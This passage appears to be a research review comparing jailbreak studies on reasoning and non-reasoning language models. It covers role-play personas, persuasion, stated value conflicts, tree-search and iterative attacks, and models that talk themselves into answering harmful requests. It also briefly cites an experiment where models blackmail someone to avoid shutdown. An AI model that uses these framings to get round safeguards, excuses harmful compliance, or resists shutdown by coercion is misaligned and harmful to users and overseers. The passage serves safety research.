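Krishna and colleagues tested the argument's conclusion directly. They paired three open reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, and ran 35 attack probes on all six. Each probe is a set of prompts of one type from garak, an automated security testing tool. The probes fell into seven categories, none of which was persuasion. Seventeen were DAN role-play, and the rest included prompt injection, requests for malware and attempts to make the model write malicious code for web pages.

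On average, attacks succeeded in 42.51% of runs on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the others. A run counted as a success only if the model complied fully. The table shows the success rate without reasoning, then the rate with it.

| Pair | All 35 probes | DAN role-play (17 probes) | Tree search (1 probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% → 34.9% | 26.0% → 26.2% | 3.7% → 81.5% |
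| Qwen2.5-Coder → QwQ | 38.8% → 39.1% | 26.1% → 31.3% | 40.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama-Nemotron | 58.6% → 53.5% | 59.6% → 65.9% | 48.1% → 25.9% |
| Average | 45.5% → 42.5% | 37.6% → 41.5% | 30.8% → 63.0% |

The three-point advantage for reasoning comes mainly from openly malicious requests. Attack success was 84.4% against the non-reasoning models and 65.5% against the reasoning models for malware, and 33.1% and 4.4% for malicious web code. With role-play, the reasoning models did worse overall, and none of the three did better than its non-reasoning partner. The overall advantage also depends on how the probes are weighted. If each of the seven categories counted equally, attack success would be slightly higher against the reasoning models, at 45.1% compared with 44.4%.

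This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning helps when the harm is obvious and helps less when the prompt also gives the model a role. Krishna and colleagues offer rationalisation as an explanation but present no reasoning traces to support it, and a difference of four points is small enough to have other causes.

The largest difference came from Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacker model generates many variations of a prompt and discards the weak ones. It succeeded about twice as often on the reasoning models (63%) as on the non-reasoning models (31%), but in the Llama pair the reasoning model was more resistant. The averages also rest on a single probe. All six success rates are multiples of 1/27, so each model probably gave only 27 replies, which would be nine prompts sampled three times each. On that count, the attack would have succeeded once against DeepSeek-V3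 and 22 times against DeepSeek-R1. That gap is too large to be chance, but nine prompts are too few to show much about tree search in general.

The pairs are not clean comparisons either, because the models differ in more than reasoning:

- Llama 3.3 is a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, while its partner is a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA.
- Qwen2.5-Coder is a coding specialist, which might make it readier to write malware whether or not it reasons.
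- The DeepSeek models are the same size, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason, and that training could have changed what it refuses even when it doesn't use a trace.

Any of these differences could account for a few percentage points in either direction.

### The same architecture with and without thinking

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger effect between two Moonshot AI models, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which have the same architecture and one trillion parameters each. Young attacked both with TEMPEST, an adaptive attack in which an attacker model holds several conversations with the target at once, drops those that are going badly, and changes its approach when the target refuses. Its approaches include claims of academic research, role-play and fiction, so the attack combines persuasion with role-play.

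Each model received the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. TEMPEST got harmful answers from Kimi K2 on 97% of them and from Kimi K2 Thinking on 42%.

This is a better control than the pairs chosen by Krishna and colleagues because it holds the developer, size and architecture constant. The 55-point gap is also too large to come from judging errors unless they affected one model far more than the other. The judge was DeepSeek V3.1, which also wrote the attacks. In a sample of 500 conversations, its verdicts matched those of an independent safety classifier 78.8% of the time. The judge alone flagged 74 conversations as harmful and the classifier alone flagged 32, so the reported rates are probably somewhat too high.

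The comparison probably does not isolate the effect of thinking, although Young says it does because the two models share their architecture and training data. The study lists them as separate models, and Moonshot probably gave the thinking version further training. If that training included more examples of refusal, Kimi K2 Thinking might resist jailbreaks better even without a reasoning trace. Reasoning also did not guarantee refusal elsewhere in the study, since Cogito 2.1, which Young lists as a reasoning model, answered 96% of the requests.

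TEMPEST may also have tested Kimi K2 Thinking less intensively than other resistant models. It stops as soon as it succeeds, so a model that keeps refusing should receive many more messages than one that complies.

| Target model | Requests answered | Messages received |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 |
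| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 7,974 |

Kimi K2 Thinking refused the most requests but received fewer messages than Cogito 2.1, which complied almost every time. This may be because TEMPEST abandons conversations with low harm scores, so consistently firm refusals could have ended the search early. If so, the 42% partly reflects that early stopping, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran an even stricter test by switching thinking on and off in a single model, Qwen3-14B. Thinking gave little or no protection against their role-play wrappers. This doesn't contradict the Kimi K2 result, because Qwen3-14B is a much smaller model and the wrappers were fixed.

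### Models that talk themselves into answering

Some reasoning models give harmful answers even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as maths and code. The models already refused harmful requests before this training, which was unrelated to safety.

The researchers sent each model 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT without adding persuasion or role-play. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, but after training, their reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was fairly low, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same for both versions.

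In 20% to 60% of these failures, the trace contained at least one sentence in which the model justified helping. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other traces, the model assumed that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story. The users had said none of this, and the models made up the same excuses that an attacker would put into a persuasive prompt or a fictional frame.

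In most of these cases, the models recognised the harm but failed to apply their rules. In more than 85% of them, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its reasoning trace, and when asked to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right at least 95% of the time.

To see what the excuses do, Yong and Bach measured two patterns of internal activity in one of the models, s1.1-7B. One pattern is linked to complying and the other to seeing a request as harmful. Whenever the trace produced an excuse, they had the model rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. On their scale, the excuses raised the compliance pattern by an average of 3.1 and lowered the harm pattern by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences moved either pattern by no more than 0.2. When the researchers strengthened the harm pattern just after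 an excuse, the model refused more often.

This is good evidence that the sentences in a trace can change how the model treats a request. A model can identify a request as harmful early in its trace and represent it as less harmful a few sentences later, so a longer trace also gives it more opportunities to make this error. Yong and Bach point out that this would explain why Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models became substantially safer when forced not to think.

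But reasoning is only part of the explanation. At the end of the user's request, before the trace began, the compliance pattern was already much stronger in s1.1-7B than in the original model. The training had made the model more willing to help in general. Many of the harmful answers also followed traces with no excuse in them. The researchers fixed the length of the traces at 500 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has much longer to reconsider.

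Yong and Bach fixed the problem by retraining s1.1-7B from the original model, adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules to the 1,000 examples of scientific and technical reasoning. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. But in about 37% of its safe replies, the model still suggested an innocent explanation for the request in its reasoning trace before refusing.

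That last result supports OpenAI's approach. Deliberative alignment also starts with a model trained to reason and be helpful without any safety data, then teaches it to reason about the rules. A developer who stops after the first stage can end up with models like the ones in this study.

### Conflicts of values

An attacker can also give a reasoning model a conflict to reason about. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a stated conflict to a harmful request, with no story around it. Some of the conflicts set two of the model's aims against each other, such as being helpful and being harmless, or being honest and protecting privacy. Others are dilemmas in which refusing supposedly has terrible consequences, such as danger to the user or harm to a larger group of people. Most of the dilemmas are persuasive prompts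 by the definition used earlier, since they give the model a reason to comply.

The table shows the share of replies judged harmful.

| Model and benchmark | Plain request | Conflicting aims | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AdvBench | 4% | 49% | 42% |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B, AdvBench | 38% | 44% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HarmfulQ (50 requests) | 0% | 12% | 18% |

The prompts also contained instructions about the form of the reasoning, which alone might have caused the increase. When the researchers kept those instructions but removed the conflict, QwQ's rate on AdvBench fell back to 4%, so the conflict caused nearly all of the increase. This control is more careful than those in the PAP studies. Adding more conflicts did not always help the attacker. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness alone reached 52% on AdvBench, compared with 47% for all eight conflicts together.

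These results fit the competing-objectives account of Wei and colleagues. An attacker who states the conflict openly prompts the model to weigh its safety rules against something else, and the model sometimes decides against the rules. Measurements inside QwQ and Llama-Nemotron are consistent with this. Adding a conflict made little difference in the early layers, which process the basic form of the text, and a larger difference in the later layers, where the researchers suggest decisions are formed. The measurements don't show directly that the model still recognised the harm.

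The study didn't test any models without reasoning, so it cannot show that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to such conflicts. Wei and colleagues had already found that jailbreaks exploiting competing objectives worked on GPT-4, which answered without reasoning first.

It is also unclear which responses the judge counted as successful attacks. The prompts directed the model to give its detailed answer in the reasoning trace, and in a cleaned-up example from the paper, the trace contains harmful steps and is followed by a refusal. If the judge counted such cases, some of the successful attacks would be harmless in a product that hides its traces. The model would still have failed to apply the rules, but only while it was thinking.

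Safety training made a large difference, as it did with self-jailbreaking. Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on three small reasoning models with stronger safety training, and no more than 3% of replies were harmful under either kind of conflict. The researchers caution that these models are less widely used and that the extra training may have somewhat reduced their general ability.

Attackers can also hijack a model's visible reasoning. Young cites one such attack, H-CoT, which cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

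### Where the argument fails

The evidence is strongest for the recognition step, at least for requests in plain language. The clearest exception so far is o3's trace for the disguised pyrotechnic question. It suggests that persuasive rewording that hides a request's purpose is more likely to prevent recognition than role-play that leaves the request intact.

The argument that reasoning makes refusals more reliable is weak where it assumes that a model will apply its rules once it has recognised the harm. Self-jailbreaking directly contradicts this assumption, because the model identifies the harm in its reasoning trace and then explains it away. The student models' inconsistent refusals are also evidence against it. The value conflicts probably are too, although those experiments didn't check whether each model had recognised the harm before it answered.

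The comparisons by Krishna and colleagues and by Young measured only final success rates, so they are relevant only to the conclusion that reasoning leads to fewer successful attacks. Both studies also compared models that reason with models that don't, so they don't show whether a model that already reasons would refuse more reliably if it reasoned for longer.

Differences in training explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Models trained to reason without any safety examples became far more likely to answer harmful requests, while those also trained to reason about safety rules mostly refused, even when their traces contained excuses for answering. Reasoning can help a model apply its rules, but only if the model has been trained to use it that way.

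## Recognising harm and complying in character

Qin and colleagues argue that role-play jailbreaks work much like self-jailbreaking. In both, the model recognises the harm and then excuses it, but in role-play the prompt supplies the excuse by giving the model a character who would help.

If models comply with harmful requests to stay in character, the character's morals should matter a great deal, because a hero has no reason to help with a crime. The MD-Trace benchmark tests this by giving harmful requests to models playing characters that range from saints to villains, and examining their reasoning traces as well as their answers.

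### Four moral levels

The characters come from Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of acting ability. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model sort fictional characters into four levels.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous, heroic and altruistic | Superman, Hermione Granger |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with personal faults or questionable methods | Iron Man, Sherlock Holmes |
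| 3. Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily being malicious | Han Solo, Jack Sparrow |
| 4. Villains | Set out to harm others or cause chaos | Voldemort, the Joker |

The levels are unevenly spaced. Each character also has labels for personality traits. In a test set of 200 characters per level, negative traits appear 2 times among the paragons, 89 among the flawed, 514 among the egoists and 934 among the villains. Positive traits fall from 521 among the flawed to 81 among the egoists. A model that simply responded to these traits would change its behaviour most sharply between those two levels.

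Yi and colleagues wanted to know how faithfully models play each kind of character. They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a character and a scene, and had another model mark the performance:

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

Here *D* is the total of the deductions for lapses in character, *D*<sub>m</sub> is the largest single deduction, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Reasoning didn't help the seven models that could run with or without it, whose average for villains was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without. Models often replaced scheming with shouting. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation even in role-play.

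Models play villains badly, but this doesn't stop them from giving harmful answers in a villain's voice, which MD-Trace shows they often do. In one of the printed examples, Claude Opus 4.1 played a cunning queen and lost marks because she gave away a vital secret too easily, when a real schemer would have kept it or sold it. An attacker who wants information only needs the villain to reveal it, even if the performance is unconvincing.

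### How good and bad characters changed the answers

Qin and colleagues took 20 characters from each level and 60 harmful tasks from the PAP dataset. For each character, they searched for related tasks, had a model pick the five that best suited the character's abilities and story, and checked the pairs by hand. This gave 400 cases, 100 per level. A helper model, instructed to keep the harmful goal and the persuasion strategy, then rewrote each request as a scene from the character's life.

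MD-Trace tests role-play added to persuasion. Its baseline gives the model the task without a persona but seems to keep the persuasion, which would help explain why Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, complied with 58% of the baseline requests.

The table shows the share of cases in which each of the eight models complied.

| Model | No persona | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
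| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
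| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

Seven of the eight models were safer when playing a paragon than with no persona, the exception being CoSER-8B, a model built for role-play. Playing a villain raised harmful compliance in six models, left it about the same in Llama-3.1-70B, and lowered it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Role-play is therefore not a weakness by itself, so an attack success rate for "role-play" means little without a description of the characters.

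Every model became less safe between the second and third levels. Safety fell by more than 56 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and by 43 points in Qwen3-8B, although Qin and colleagues give the larger figure for the whole Qwen3 family. They interpret the drop as an abrupt breakdown in safety, but it could equally reflect how the scale is built, since the characters' traits also turn from mostly good to mostly bad at this point.

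With about 100 cases per level, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points. The true margin is probably larger because the cases involve only 20 characters. This error could explain many of the small differences, but not the large ones.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, is another source of doubt. It classified whether a reply complied with the harmful request, not whether the help was specific or correct, so a villain's vague boast might count as compliance. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 cases and agreed closely with its classifications (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they applied the same standard.

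Villains might also have received easier tasks. In a control with Qwen3-32B, the researchers swapped the tasks of the paragons and the villains. Paragons complied with 27% of their own tasks and 18% of the villains' tasks, while villains complied with 59% of each set, so the character mattered more than the task. However, 59% is far below the 86% in the main experiment and no higher than the 60% the model reached on the same tasks with no persona. Qin and colleagues warn against merging the control with the main results but do not explain the gap. A good character lowered compliance in both runs, but a villain raised it only in the main experiment.

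### The persona and the scene

The rewritten prompts add both a persona and a scene. To separate their effects, Qin and colleagues also ran a version that gave the model the persona but left the request unchanged. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, from adding the persona to the bare task and then adding the scene.

| Level | Qwen3-32B, persona | Qwen3-32B, scene | DeepSeek-V3.2, persona | DeepSeek-V3.2, scene |
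|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragons | −18 | −24 | −32 | +2 |
| Flawed but good | −18 | −13 | −25 | +6 |
| Egoists | +19 | +7 | +24 | +8 |
| Villains | +32 | −4 | +29 | +9 |

Both models complied less when playing good characters and more when playing bad ones. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, a persona alone added only 3.7 points, but all the personas were respectable professionals. A villain persona seems to have a much stronger effect, although the two studies used different models and requests.

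Qin and colleagues conclude that the scene generally amplifies the persona's effect. The Qwen3-32B results fit this conclusion at the first three levels. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the scene raised compliance slightly at every level, even for paragons, which isn't amplification. Each of those increases is small enough to be due to chance.

The persona was the main cause of compliance in the two models that the researchers analysed in detail, but not in all eight. With only a villain's persona, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 36% of requests, 20 points below its rate with no persona. Adding a scene brought the rate back up to 57%. CoSER-8B complied with at most 3% of requests when it had only a persona, but with 40% for egoists and villains once a scene was added.

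### Knowing but doing

Suppose the user in the detective-novel example asks the model to play an incurable gossip. In its trace, the model might note that it isn't supposed to give away endings, then reason that it must reveal this one because a gossip would never keep it secret. Qin and colleagues call this pattern "knowing but doing".

They describe it using psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which explains how people convince themselves that their moral standards don't apply to something they are about to do. People keep their standards but reinterpret the act. Bandura listed eight ways of doing this, including moral justification (the act serves a higher purpose), euphemism, and disregarding the consequences.

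Qin and colleagues adapted the list to reasoning traces, without claiming that models feel guilt. In their version, moral justification means arguing that the model must comply to stay true to its character. Disregard of consequences means arguing that no harm can follow because the story is fictional.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini to look for these arguments in the traces of the four models whose reasoning is visible. With villains, the argument from character appeared in about 90% or more of the traces from three models. The argument from fiction appeared in no more than 8% of the traces from any model, though it might seem the obvious excuse in role-play. Three of the eight categories never appeared. The psychology is therefore less useful than it first looks, because nearly everything the researchers found falls under one category, which they had redefined. Bandura meant it to cover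 appeals to a higher moral purpose, and fidelity to a role is not much like that.

### How often recognition and compliance coincide

The judge also recorded whether each trace identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy. Qin and colleagues report how often this happened and how often the model complied, but not how often both happened in the same case. The two rates still set limits. If *R* is the share of cases with recognition and *C* the share with compliance, then:

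$$\max(0,\, R + C - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(R, C)$$

For Qwen3-32B playing villains, *R* is 66% and *C* is 86%. These add up to 152%, so at least 52% of the cases must have involved both.

| Model, playing villains | Recognised the harm | Argued from character | Complied | Recognised and complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 52–66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% | 47–64% |
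| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% | 28–54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% | 0–4% |

This works only if both rates describe the same cases, which they almost certainly do. All of DeepSeek-V3.2's percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 99, and all of Qwen3-8B's to whole numbers out of 98, which would be unlikely if the samples differed.

Recognising harm and complying anyway is therefore common in three of the four models, but less common than Qin and colleagues state. They write that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the trace justifies compliance after identifying the harm. Qwen3-32B complied in 86 of 100 cases but recognised the harm in only 66, so the figure for that model can't be above 77%. The 92% matches the share of all its villain traces that contain the argument from character, with or without any recognition of harm. The judge was also told to check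 only whether each element was present, not which came first.

At least 20 of Qwen3-32B's 86 harmful answers followed reasoning traces with no mention of the harm. Some role-play jailbreaks apparently work more simply, by preventing any mention of it.

GPT-OSS-20B shows that recognising harm can lead a model to refuse even under these prompts. It recognised the harm most often and complied least. By the same calculation, it complied in at most 4% of the cases where it recognised the harm, while Qwen3-32B complied in at least 79%. But GPT-OSS-20B hardly played the role, scoring 0.16 out of 1 for role fidelity, compared with 0.39 for Qwen3-32B.

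These figures depend on what counts as recognition. When a model playing a villain remarks with relish that a plan is illegal, it has identified the request as illegal, and the judge might count that as recognition. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, use a stricter test, under which a sentence in the trace counts as aware of safety only if it recognises the harm and also uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. Most of the knowing-but-doing cases would fail this test, because the model mentions the harm and carries on. Depending on the test, the same trace could be read as knowing compliance or as a failure to take the danger seriously.

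Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *HarmThoughts* when they labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces. They label a warning that something is illegal as acknowledging risk if a refusal follows, and as "performative safety" if harmful help follows. This is sensible for describing a trace, but because the label depends on the outcome, researchers can't use it to test whether sincere warnings lead to refusals.

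Their data also suggest that models often produce harmful content without first justifying it. In 70% of the traces that produced such content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor a justification. A justification could have appeared earlier, since the median trace was 49 sentences long. Their requests were also a mix of plain and adversarial ones, whereas every prompt in MD-Trace supplies a character. That may be the main reason justifications based on character are common in MD-Trace.

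### A category close to its own outcome

Explaining compliance by the argument from character is close to circular. The judge had to decide whether the model argues that it must comply to stay faithful to its persona. A trace can hardly fit that description unless the model is leaning towards compliance, and in a role-play prompt the persona is the natural thing to mention.

Qwen3-8B argued for compliance in 93.9% of villain cases but complied in 73.5%, so in at least a fifth of the cases it argued for compliance and then didn't comply. Qin and colleagues also compared how well harmful answers were predicted by their set of justifications and by a plain label for whether the model stuck to its persona. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.84 for the justifications and 0.72 for the persona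 label.

That comparison answers the worry that the justifications add nothing to the fact of playing a role, but it does little to resolve the circularity, because a measure that includes "argues that it must comply" ought to predict compliance better than one that doesn't. A more informative category would leave compliance out of its definition. For example, it could include any trace that describes what the character values, and researchers could then test whether that predicts the answer.

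### Whether traces reveal causes

Even a well-defined argument in a trace may not influence the answer. The model might already be set to comply when it starts to reason, and the trace might then explain that decision without having caused it.

Qin and colleagues hid the models' final answers from a judge and asked it to predict from the reasoning traces alone whether each model would comply or refuse. Its predictions matched the outcome 93.5% of the time. The researchers take this to suggest that the traces contain signals relevant to the decision and are not only explanations after the fact.

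The check rules out traces that are unrelated to the answer, which is useful to anyone who wants to monitor models by reading their reasoning. But it doesn't show whether the reasoning in a trace caused the model's decision. A trace that rationalised a decision already made would predict the answer just as well, because a justification for complying also indicates that the model will comply. Many traces also plan or draft the answer, which makes the prediction easy.

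To find out whether a reason matters, researchers have to remove it and see what changes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with a scenario in which models blackmail someone who is about to shut them down. Some traces contained statements that the model's own survival came first. The researchers cut the trace at such a sentence and had the model continue from there repeatedly, until they had versions in which the idea never came back. The models' choices hardly changed, even though a reader of the original traces would naturally have concluded that the models acted to save themselves. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

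The same method would suit MD-Trace, though Qin and colleagues did not use it. A researcher would cut each villain's trace at the statement that the model must stay in character, regenerate the rest until that idea no longer appears, and count the harmful answers. If compliance stayed near 86%, the reasoning about character would not be causing it.

Other experiments suggest that at least some of these arguments do not cause the model to comply. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping with serious harm. They then rewarded this model and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After this training, both complied at about the same rate. The model trained on the rules argued that they did not apply before giving 92% of its harmful answers, compared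 with 34% for the original. So a model can learn to comply with or without an excuse, and what it writes depends partly on which rules it has to explain away. A model playing Voldemort may likewise cite the character because it has rules to explain away.

The outcome can also often be predicted before the reasoning starts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B from MD-Trace. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its trace, could predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. When the researchers cut a trace off after a fifth of its length and sampled several answers from that point, the answers seldom differed in whether they refused.

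Ri and colleagues also looked for places where a trace swung between refusal and compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text, so the reasoning did sometimes change the decision. Their prompts were not built around villains, but the result fits the MD-Trace finding, since a persona is part of the prompt and the model processes it before generating any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report something similar for a harmless decision, whether to use a tool. When they flipped the decision by altering the model's internal state, the model often generated reasoning that supported the new choice.

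Inserting text into a model's reasoning trace can also leave its answers almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues made models begin their reasoning with text that led towards compliance, which requires more access than an ordinary user has. On one set of harmful requests, the share of a Gemma model's traces that were safety-aware fell from 89% to 52%, but the share of its answers that were safe fell only from 99% to 97%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Macar and colleagues found that sentences inserted by others tend to have little effect on a model, while sentences it could have written itself have more.

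However, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that the content of the trace partly determines whether one small model refuses. In the self-jailbreaking experiments, rewriting an excuse also changed how strongly the model represented the request as harmful. An argument from character could therefore add to a tendency the persona has already created, but no one has yet measured how much it adds.

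Llama-3.1-70B writes no reasoning trace, yet its harmful compliance rose from 35% with flawed characters to 76% with egoists, so the increase doesn't require a written justification. Compliance rose by 41 points in Llama and 57 in Qwen3-32B, but the models differ in too many ways for the 16-point difference to measure the effect of reasoning. Llama's increase is also consistent with the weakened link between recognising harm and refusing that Chowdhury and colleagues measured in models answering without reasoning.

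## Persuasion, role-play and search compared

Most studies of persuasion and role-play test one kind of attack, using their own requests and judge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested several kinds on the same requests against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Four attacks on three Claude models

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in 10 categories and 55 subcategories. The attacks differ in how many prompts they send and whether they adapt to the replies.

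| Attack | Prompts sent for each request | Uses the target's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (PAP) | One | No |
| Static templates | Six, one for each template | No |
| Tree search (TAP) | Up to 36, in three rounds | Yes |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | Up to 96, in eight parallel streams | Yes |

An attacker model using tree search to get the ending of the detective novel might start with three prompts, in which a teacher, a librarian and a film producer each need to know it. It would then drop the prompts that got the worst replies and rewrite the one whose reply came closest to revealing the ending.

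During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, then reviewed every flagged reply. A reply counted as a success only if at least four judges rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
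| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The first three rows give the share of requests that got a harmful answer. The last row gives the share of prompts that did, since each request went through six templates. Iterative refinement covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

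All of these rates are low compared with those for small open models, but they are not negligible. Tree search got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 667 requests and from Fable 5.1 on 685, without a human expert writing the prompts.

The tests used a developer interface, without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product. Anthropic reports that those instructions improved how Claude Opus 5, a later model, handled harmful requests in both single prompts and conversations. The rates might therefore be lower in the chat product.

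### Requests that got no reply

The models often returned nothing at all. An empty reply can't be harmful, so each success rate is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reply}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reply})$$

Franco gives each model's overall success rate and its success rate among replies, counting any text as a reply, including a written refusal. Dividing the first rate by the second shows how often the model replied.

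| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: got a reply | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: success among replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: got a reply | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: success among replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Among replies, tree search succeeds at similar rates on all three models, while persuasion succeeds about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ much more in their resistance to persuasive framing than to search.

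Empty replies can't explain Fable 5's low rate of harmful answers to persuasive prompts, because it replied to about 4,800 of them and gave only 33 harmful answers.

The conclusion about search is less secure. Looking only at replies assumes that the unanswered requests would have had the same results as the answered ones. If most of Fable 5's empty replies replaced refusals, the overall rate of 5.0% is a better measure of its weakness than 9.7%. The three models also replied to different sets of requests, so their rates among replies are not directly comparable.

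The cause of the empty replies is also unclear. Franco treats them as the model declining to engage, but a filter outside the model could also produce them. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk cybersecurity work on Fable 5, including some legitimate professional work. That may partly explain why persuasion succeeded on none of the cybersecurity requests sent to Fable 5 and tree search on only 0.6%.

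### How much depends on the judges

The five judges were unevenly strict. Of 6,840 flagged replies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, with the other three between 58% and 66%. Franco kept every vote, which makes it possible to see how the results change with the number of votes required. These rates combine tree search and persuasion:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
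|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Two | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| Three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| Four (the rule used) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, and better when the rule is stricter, so whether Fable 5.1 is the weakest of the three depends on how clearly harmful an answer must be to count as a success. The steep fall in the last row is mostly due to one judge, Gemini, because a unanimous verdict needs its vote.

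An earlier version of the study, from June 2026, used three judges and a simple majority. One judge confirmed nearly everything, so in practice a success needed only one more vote. By that standard, tree search succeeded on 11.51% of requests to Opus 4.8 and persuasion on 3.67%. Changing the panel cut the rate for tree search by about a quarter and the rate for persuasion by about a fifth, but tree search still succeeded roughly three times as often.

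The panel could remove false successes but could not find harmful replies that the scoring model had missed. No one has checked a large sample by hand. In a small sample of persuasion successes on Fable 5.1, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the requested material. Franco argues that the panel was right to count these and a judge who read only the opening lines would get them wrong.

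False successes also affect how iterative refinement runs, because it stops as soon as the scoring model flags a success. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged for this attack on Opus 4.8, which implies that about 1,800 of the 4,346 searches stopped at a success the panel later rejected. Some of them might have found a real success if they had continued. Persuasion avoids this problem because it sends one prompt regardless of the result.

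### Different weaknesses in different subjects

The table shows the results by category of harm. Each cell gives the success rate for tree search, followed by the rate for persuasion.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 8.0% / 2.9% | 8.2% / 0.6% | 13.9% / 11.3% |
| Privacy and data | 4.8% / 1.2% | 1.2% / 0.0% | 1.2% / 1.0% |
| Physical safety | 6.7% / 1.6% | 3.4% / 0.8% | 9.1% / 7.1% |
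| Criminal and economic | 11.5% / 4.9% | 2.9% / 0.5% | 11.3% / 15.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% / 7.0% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 1.2% |
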